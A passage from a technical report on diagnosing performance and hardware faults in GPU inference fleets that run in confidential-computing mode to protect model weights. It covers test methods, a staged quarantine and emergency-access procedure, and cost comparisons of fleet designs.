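Random weights hide problems that depend on what the model has learned:

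- **Expert routing.** A trained model sends similar text to the same experts, whereas random weights distribute tokens in a different pattern. An engineer can make the copy follow the average expert loads recorded in production, but this won't reproduce short bursts.
- **Output length.** A random model doesn't know when an answer is complete, so it may stop at once or continue to the limit. The test should set reply lengths from production statistics. Otherwise, given the effect of reply length on the B200s, even the normal slowdown will be wrong.
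- **Numerical errors.** Random weights may never produce the extreme values that cause an overflow in the real model. Their output is nonsense anyway, so nobody can see whether an error has made it worse.

Weight values also affect power use. A copy of the model with its weights set to zero draws less power than the real model and may run at a higher clock speed, which would hide a problem caused by heat.

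### Replayed and synthetic traffic

Replaying recorded requests reproduces their timing, their lengths and the text that determines expert load. But the recording contains users' prompts, so the test host needs the same protection as production. The test host also needs the real weights for expert load to be realistic, and operators shouldn't put those on a GPU in CC-DevTools mode. Replay is therefore best done on a closed host in CC-On mode, using timing measurements from the serving software.

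Synthetic requests avoid the privacy problem. An engineer can record only the arrival time, prompt length and reply length of each real request, and fill the prompts with invented text. The arrival times are worth keeping because Martínez Ibarra and colleagues found the longest delays with bursty traffic, even though the average rate was the same. Invented text won't reproduce how real prompts distribute work among the model's experts. It can also miss the benefit of caching when many real prompts begin with the same instructions, unless the engineer gives the invented prompts a similar shared opening.

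Engineers have to repeat these tests to find small regressions. For their most important B200 measurement, Asad and Grunseid ran each configuration five times in each of two sessions and measured losses of 3.6% and 2.8%. One run before a driver update and one after could not reliably reveal a 1% change.

### Timing inside the serving software

The serving program can record when each request arrived, when its first token appeared and how long each later token took. These timings use the CPU's clock, so CC-On doesn't distort them. The program can also record batch sizes, queue lengths and the number of tokens sent to each expert. The token counts are a good substitute for counters when diagnosing uneven expert load, because they measure it directly.

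The timings show which stage is slow but not which kernel. A long wait for the first token may also be due only to a long queue. Wang and colleagues found that Mistral-7B's first token arrived about 20% sooner in confidential mode at two moderate loads, although total throughput was lower. Engineers should therefore consider the delay together with throughput and queue length.

Utilization and power readings can narrow down the cause. Asad and Grunseid observed three patterns when a confidential host was slower than an ordinary one:

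| Utilization | Power | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | The GPU was waiting for copies to the CPU |
| Higher | Not stated | The GPU was busy with encrypted NVLink traffic |
| 100% | Higher | Earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state, and a restart fixed it |

The last pattern made one early test show a 16% loss for a workload that really lost 2%.

Records of individual requests can reveal something about the users, and expert counts can reveal something about their prompts. The CVM should therefore send out only averages over many requests.

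### Comparing identical hosts

A fleet contains many hosts with the same hardware, software and model. If one host becomes slower than the rest under similar traffic, the likely cause is its hardware or configuration. The software or the traffic is the more likely cause if all the hosts slow down together. Within a host, a program can find a slow GPU without recording a trace by running the same short calculation on each GPU and comparing the times.

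An operator can also test a driver change by comparison, installing the new driver on 50 hosts and leaving 50 others unchanged. If each host's throughput normally varies by 2%, the difference between the two groups' averages will typically vary by only 0.4%, so a 1% regression should be visible. The operator has to divide traffic between the groups at random, or differences in users' requests could look like an effect of the driver.

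These comparisons show where a problem is but not why it occurs. That is often enough for the operator to fix it by replacing a host or returning to the old driver. The comparisons can't detect a weakness that every host has always had, such as a poorly chosen kernel.

None of these studies measures how much longer engineers take to find a problem without counters. Asad and Grunseid's investigation is the closest evidence. They explained a 30% to 40% performance loss mainly with a small test program, CPU-side tracing and comparisons between modes. But they could freely switch their host in and out of confidential mode, which a team running a live service can't do.

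### Anthropic's three serving bugs

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows how restricted access can slow a diagnosis. It describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September. The restriction was a privacy control on users' data rather than confidential computing, and the bugs affected quality more than speed. But the engineers faced a similar problem because the faults appeared in production and their tests missed them.

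The first bug sent some requests to servers configured for much longer conversations. It affected about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model from 5 August. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then increased that share, which peaked at 16% on 31 August. The second bug came from a faulty configuration on servers with Google's TPU chips, and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

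The third bug was in the compiler for those chips. It sometimes made the model discard the most likely next token, but only with certain batch sizes and configurations. Its behaviour also depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so a profiler might have hidden the bug even if engineers had been free to use one in production.

Anthropic says its internal controls limit how and when engineers can see users' conversations, especially those that users haven't reported as feedback. Engineers therefore couldn't examine the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. The company doesn't estimate how much time this added to the investigation. It also blames tests that were too imprecise to detect the decline, and confusion from three overlapping bugs with different symptoms.

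Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive quality tests, deciding to run them continuously on production systems, and planning tools for investigating users' reports without sacrificing privacy, rather than by giving engineers wider access. As a precaution, it also reversed the change behind the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, although its engineers had never managed to reproduce the bug on that model.

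## A diagnostic procedure for protected hosts, with its cost

When one host malfunctions and others with the same software do not, the operator has to find out whether the hardware is faulty. Reversing a change, which let Anthropic deal with a bug its engineers never reproduced, doesn't help in this case. CC-On also blocks several of the best tools for checking the hardware.

An operator can start with simple tests on the protected host and remove the weights before anyone uses more powerful tools. The first steps in the table follow NVIDIA's general guidelines for GPU faults (2026). The later steps and the conditions for moving from one step to the next are suggestions, not an industry standard.

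| Step | GPU mode and weights | When to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Read health data | CC-On, real weights, still serving | An error code calls for it, or the host stays slow or gives wrong results |
| Drain the host | CC-On, real weights, no new requests | Replies have finished and the logs are on another machine |
| Test inside the CVM | CC-On, real weights, then none | The results are on record, whatever they are |
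| Reset and retest | CC-On, weights reloaded after attestation | A test fails, or the fault returns within 30 days |
| Run vendor diagnostics in quarantine | CC-Off, no weights or keys | The tests find nothing; if they find a fault, go straight to repair |
| Reproduce the problem | CC-DevTools, random weights | The problem doesn't appear, and it is too costly or dangerous to leave unexplained |
| Open emergency access | Real weights on one isolated host | The approved time is over |
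| Repair or return | CC-On, test key first | The host passes attestation and its hardware tests |

Eight-GPU services on Hopper use PPCIe instead of CC-On.

### Steps on the protected host

NVIDIA advises engineers to start by noting what happened, whether other machines show the same behaviour, and whether the driver or the application has changed recently. If many hosts slow down after an update, the operator should roll back the update instead of draining hosts one by one.

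Error codes show how urgent the problem is. After a memory error that the GPU contained, NVIDIA says to restart only the affected program and reset the GPU at a convenient time. After an uncontained error, it advises an immediate reboot unless the GPU is partitioned. Confidential computing excludes partitions, so the reboot advice applies to every protected host. According to NVIDIA's *Working with Xid Errors*, nvidia-smi can also show a recommended recovery action, which the driver reports as XID 154.

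Draining should be quick on a serving host, because most replies take seconds or minutes. Research jobs can run much longer. In one incident on the Delta supercomputer, Cui and colleagues counted 23 hours from the start of draining to the end of the reboot.

The operator should run the tests inside the CVM before the reset, because the reset might hide an intermittent fault. The operator can first run the production model on a fixed prompt and compare the output with a healthy host's. The serving program then has to free its memory so that DCGM can run its tests. NVIDIA says the longest standard set of tests takes about 30 minutes.

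On Hopper and later GPUs with NVSwitches, a virtual machine can reset a GPU only if the hypervisor permits it. Otherwise someone has to restart the virtual machine. A customer who rents hosts should find out in advance whether the provider allows resets. In either case, the CVM has to pass attestation and load the weights again before it can repeat the test with the production model.

A host that passes after the reset can return to service, but the operator should keep a record of the fault. The 30-day limit in the table is arbitrary, but without some limit, a GPU with an intermittent fault could go through the same reset every week.

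### One suspect GPU takes out the whole host

According to NVIDIA's notes for Confidential Containers 1.0.0, every GPU on a host must be configured for confidential computing, so the operator can't switch one suspect GPU to CC-Off while the other seven keep serving. Version 1.1.0 adds support for the B300, but its notes list no change to this rule.

The rule against mixing modes adds no downtime if one model uses all eight GPUs, because the model stops when any of them is taken offline. It matters for smaller models that each run on one GPU. The rule may be a limit of NVIDIA's support rather than of the hardware. NVIDIA's R580 notes describe a driver setting for NVSwitch hosts where a virtual machine has a single GPU in CC-Off. Even if mixing modes works, the operator would be running powerful diagnostic tools on a host that still holds weights.

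### The quarantine pool

The quarantine pool is a group of hosts that can't obtain the weights, so engineers and vendors can use almost any tool on them. The operator should move a host there in this order:

1. Remove the host from the list of machines that may receive weight keys.
2. Shut down the CVM and switch off the power for several minutes, which clears device memory.
3. Remove any drive that may hold weights, dumps or checkpoints.
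4. Connect the host to a network that can't reach the serving hosts, the stored weights or the key server.
5. Switch all eight GPUs to CC-Off.

Removing the host from the key list comes first because it limits the harm from a mistake in any later step. If someone connects the host to the wrong network, for example, the key server will still refuse it.

Software might also change a quarantined host's GPU mode during a test. NVIDIA says its Confidential Computing Manager for Kubernetes switches all GPUs to confidential computing mode by default, so quarantined hosts should be outside the manager's control.

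In the pool, the operator can install the GPU driver on the host and give a vendor's technician root access to run the field diagnostics that NVIDIA usually requires before a return. The operator should leave the serving software off the host at this stage, since the vendor's tests don't need it and it could reveal the model's architecture.

According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, hosts that use confidential computing with Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later can't go back to 1.7.1 or earlier. An engineer who suspects that the update caused a problem would therefore need a host that never received it to test this. Keeping one or two such hosts in the pool is reasonable, because missing security fixes do less harm on hosts that hold no weights.

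### Reproducing the problem with random weights

Some problems appear only when the serving software is running and transfers are encrypted. An engineer can look for these on a host in the same pool by setting the GPUs to CC-DevTools mode and loading random weights of the right size and format. This works for a B200 host or a single Hopper GPU, but for an eight-GPU Hopper service the engineer has to use CC-Off.

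If the problem doesn't appear, the operator should weigh the harm of leaving it undiagnosed against the risk of exposing the weights. When only one GPU is suspect, retiring it is nearly always better. Emergency access makes sense when a problem affects many hosts or gives users wrong answers, and engineers can't avoid it by returning to older software.

### Emergency access to real weights

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires that any attempt to debug a protected container or dump its memory either fail or go through a "break-glass" procedure without exposing the model or its keys. A break-glass procedure gives emergency access that bypasses normal controls and leaves a record. NVIDIA applies the same test to virtual machines, where it also covers remote login, the console and memory dumps made through the hypervisor.

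Reading real weights goes further than NVIDIA's tests allow, so the operator needs a separate written exception. RAND's SL3 leaves some room for one, since it would let up to 50 people work directly with weights on an isolated network. Suitable conditions would be:

- Two people approve each session, and at least one of them doesn't belong to the team that wants access.
- The host has no connection to any network except a monitored console and a separate key server.
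- The key server accepts only one software image on one host, for a few hours.
- A second person watches the session, and someone reviews every file before it leaves.
- At the end, the operator revokes the image's approval, switches off the host and wipes or destroys its drives.

With a separate key server, nobody has to weaken the rules for production. Switching off the host is essential because a key's expiry doesn't remove weights the host has already decrypted.

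If the error occurs in one of the trillion-parameter model's 80 similar layers, the engineers may need only that layer, which is about 12.5 GB, or 1.25% of the weights. The operator can encrypt a copy of that layer with its own key and load only that copy, using random weights for the rest of the model if the program needs them. This fails if the fault depends on realistic values from earlier layers, unless the engineers also have a recording of those values, which may contain users' data.

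### Repair or return

NVIDIA asks that support requests include system details, its bug-report archive, the Fabric Manager and DCGM logs, and, where possible, links to the application's source code. An operator can send source code for a test program that reproduces the fault, rather than for the serving program.

A host returning to service needs the current firmware and all eight GPUs in CC-On or PPCIe mode. New firmware changes the evidence in the attestation report, so NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires the operator to update the reference values before releasing production keys. The key server can first release a worthless test key. If the release succeeds and a second person has inspected the hardware, the operator can put the host back on the list of machines allowed to receive production keys.

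The usual start-up checks also need adjusting. NVIDIA's general guidelines suggest confirming that the modules for GPUDirect RDMA and GDRCopy are loaded. On a protected host, where GPUDirect RDMA doesn't work and GDRCopy probably doesn't either, the check should confirm that both modules are absent.

### What the extra diagnosis costs

Consider a fleet of 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 hosts. Assume that 5% of the GPUs need diagnosis each year, and that the protected procedure takes each host out of service for 12 hours longer than an ordinary one would. Both figures are assumptions. The average loss is:

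GPUs out of service = cases per year × extra hours × 8 ÷ 8,760

The 5,000 cases a year, or about 14 a day, keep an average of 55 GPUs out of service at any one time, which is 0.05% of the fleet. About 48 of the 55 are healthy GPUs that share a host with a suspect one. If every GPU served its own small model, removing the whole-host rule would therefore save at most 0.05% of capacity.

Published figures allow a more pessimistic estimate. Meta's failure rate while training Llama 3 corresponds to about 20% of GPUs a year, though that includes failures that wouldn't need this procedure. The 23 hours from the incident on Delta can replace the assumed 12, though they come from a single example and cover the whole recovery, not just the extra time.

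| Cases per year | Extra hours per case | Average GPUs out of service | Share of fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%, assumed) | 12 (assumed) | 11 | 0.01% |
| 5,000 (5%, assumed) | 12 (assumed) | 55 | 0.05% |
| 5,000 (5%, assumed) | 23 (Delta incident) | 105 | 0.11% |
| 19,700 (20%, Llama 3 rate) | 12 (assumed) | 216 | 0.22% |
| 19,700 (20%, Llama 3 rate) | 23 (Delta incident) | 414 | 0.41% |

Ordinary faults already take more GPUs out of service than the diagnostic procedure would under most of these estimates. Cui and colleagues found that Delta's GPU hosts were available 99.5% of the time. The same availability in the example fleet would mean 500 GPUs out of service, so the basic estimate of 55 would add about a tenth to that number. Cui and colleagues also projected that a larger system would need 5% to 20% spare capacity to cope with failures, and a quarter of that if availability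 rose to 99.9%. A serving fleet should need less spare capacity, because the loss of one host doesn't stop the others.

An undetected slowdown can waste much more GPU time than the extra diagnosis uses. If the whole fleet runs 1% slower, the operator loses the work of 1,000 GPUs, which is 18 times the basic estimate. In 20 days, that loss equals a year of the extra diagnosis. A 3% slowdown loses the work of 3,000 GPUs. A 0.1% slowdown loses the work of 100, which is still more than the basic estimate but less than the three highest estimates in the table.

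How long a slowdown lasts matters as much as its size. A 1% slowdown that engineers fix after a month wastes the equivalent of about 82 GPUs, averaged over the year. An operator should therefore judge the restrictions mainly by how much they delay the search for performance problems, and less by how many hours faulty hosts spend in quarantine.

### How the procedure can fail

An engineer may return a host to production with its GPUs still in CC-DevTools mode, and the host can look normal. Readings from its performance counters are one sign of this mistake, because CC-On should disable them. The operator can also check the mode of every GPU daily against the list of quarantined hosts, and raise an alarm if any GPU outside quarantine is in CC-DevTools.

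That mistake exposes the weights only if the key server also accepts the host, even though the attestation report shows the mode. A likely reason for accepting it is a testing exception that someone forgot to remove. Random weights need no key, so production has no need for such an exception. The operator can find one by regularly repeating the worthless-key test from a host in CC-DevTools. If the key server ever releases a real key to such a host, the operator would need to switch the host off as well as block further keys, because the weights stay in memory while it is on.

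Full core dumps from the quarantine pool should contain only random weights. They become dangerous if somebody has copied the real model into the pool to make a test more realistic. One sign of this is a transfer of hundreds of gigabytes into the pool from anywhere except the approved source of test files. The operator can also generate the random weights from a recorded seed, so that a program can recreate them and check whether a dump contains anything else. Even a dump with only random weights includes compiled GPU code, so someone should review it before sending it to a vendor.

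Emergency access can become routine because it often gives an answer sooner than the other steps. If 1% of the 5,000 cases a year reached it, there would be 50 sessions, almost one a week. Warning signs include repeated extensions, the same two approvers every time, and requests to diagnose a kind of fault that has occurred before. After two or three sessions for similar faults, the engineers should write a test that runs inside the CVM and reports only the result.

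### Three fleet designs compared

An operator could leave the fleet in CC-Off with ordinary controls, put every host in CC-On, or use CC-On with a small unprotected pool for diagnosis. The comparison uses the same 100,000 GPUs and the basic rate of 5,000 cases a year. It estimates the performance lost to encryption from NVIDIA's claim that confidential computing delivers 98% of normal performance.

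Without a pool, we assume that one case in five can't be solved inside the CVM and that the host then leaves the fleet for two weeks. With a pool, we assume the operator reserves 20 hosts for reproducing problems, in addition to the faulty hosts that pass through the pool. The table gives the average loss compared with the CC-Off design.

| Loss, in GPUs | CC-Off with ordinary controls | CC-On everywhere | CC-On with a pool |
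|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Extra time out of service | 0 | 350 | 55 |
| Hosts reserved for tests | 0 | 0 | 160 |
| Total | 0 | 2,350 | 2,215 |
| Total if a 1% slowdown stays unexplained only without a pool | 0 | 3,350 | 2,215 |

The 2% loss is the vendor's figure. Asad and Grunseid measured a similar loss for well-configured inference on B200s, but a loss of 30% to 40% with standard serving software. At 35%, the loss from encryption would equal the output of 35,000 GPUs, and the differences in diagnosis would hardly matter. An operator moving to CC-On should therefore tune its serving software first.

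**CC-Off with ordinary controls** gives engineers the fastest diagnosis, keeps GPUDirect RDMA, and works on hardware without confidential computing. But anyone with root on a serving host can still read the weights, so this design suits an operator that owns its data centres and mainly fears bulk theft by outsiders.

**CC-On everywhere** has the simplest rules, since every host must pass the same attestation and there is no unprotected pool to misuse. It suits a customer who rents hosts and can exchange a faulty one for another. The provider then runs its diagnostics after the customer has left, and it is the provider who goes without the host for two weeks. However, the customer has no machine of its own for profiling a slow kernel.

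**CC-On with a small pool** suits an operator that owns a large fleet. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* allows confidential and ordinary hosts in one cluster. A separate cluster is safer, because an administrator of a shared one could move a host between the two groups by mistake.

If faulty hosts came back in less than about eight days, using CC-On everywhere would lose fewer GPUs than keeping the pool, unless the pool also helped engineers find slowdowns. In a large fleet, that help would probably justify the pool, since ending a single 1% slowdown two months earlier would save as much capacity as the 20 reserved hosts take up in a year. In a fleet of 50 hosts, reserving even two would take 4% of capacity, but a small operator can instead convert a host when it needs one.

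Production use of either CC-On design also requires a licence, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, although the confidential computing features are free for research and trials. The document gives no price, so an operator has to add the fee to the losses in the table.
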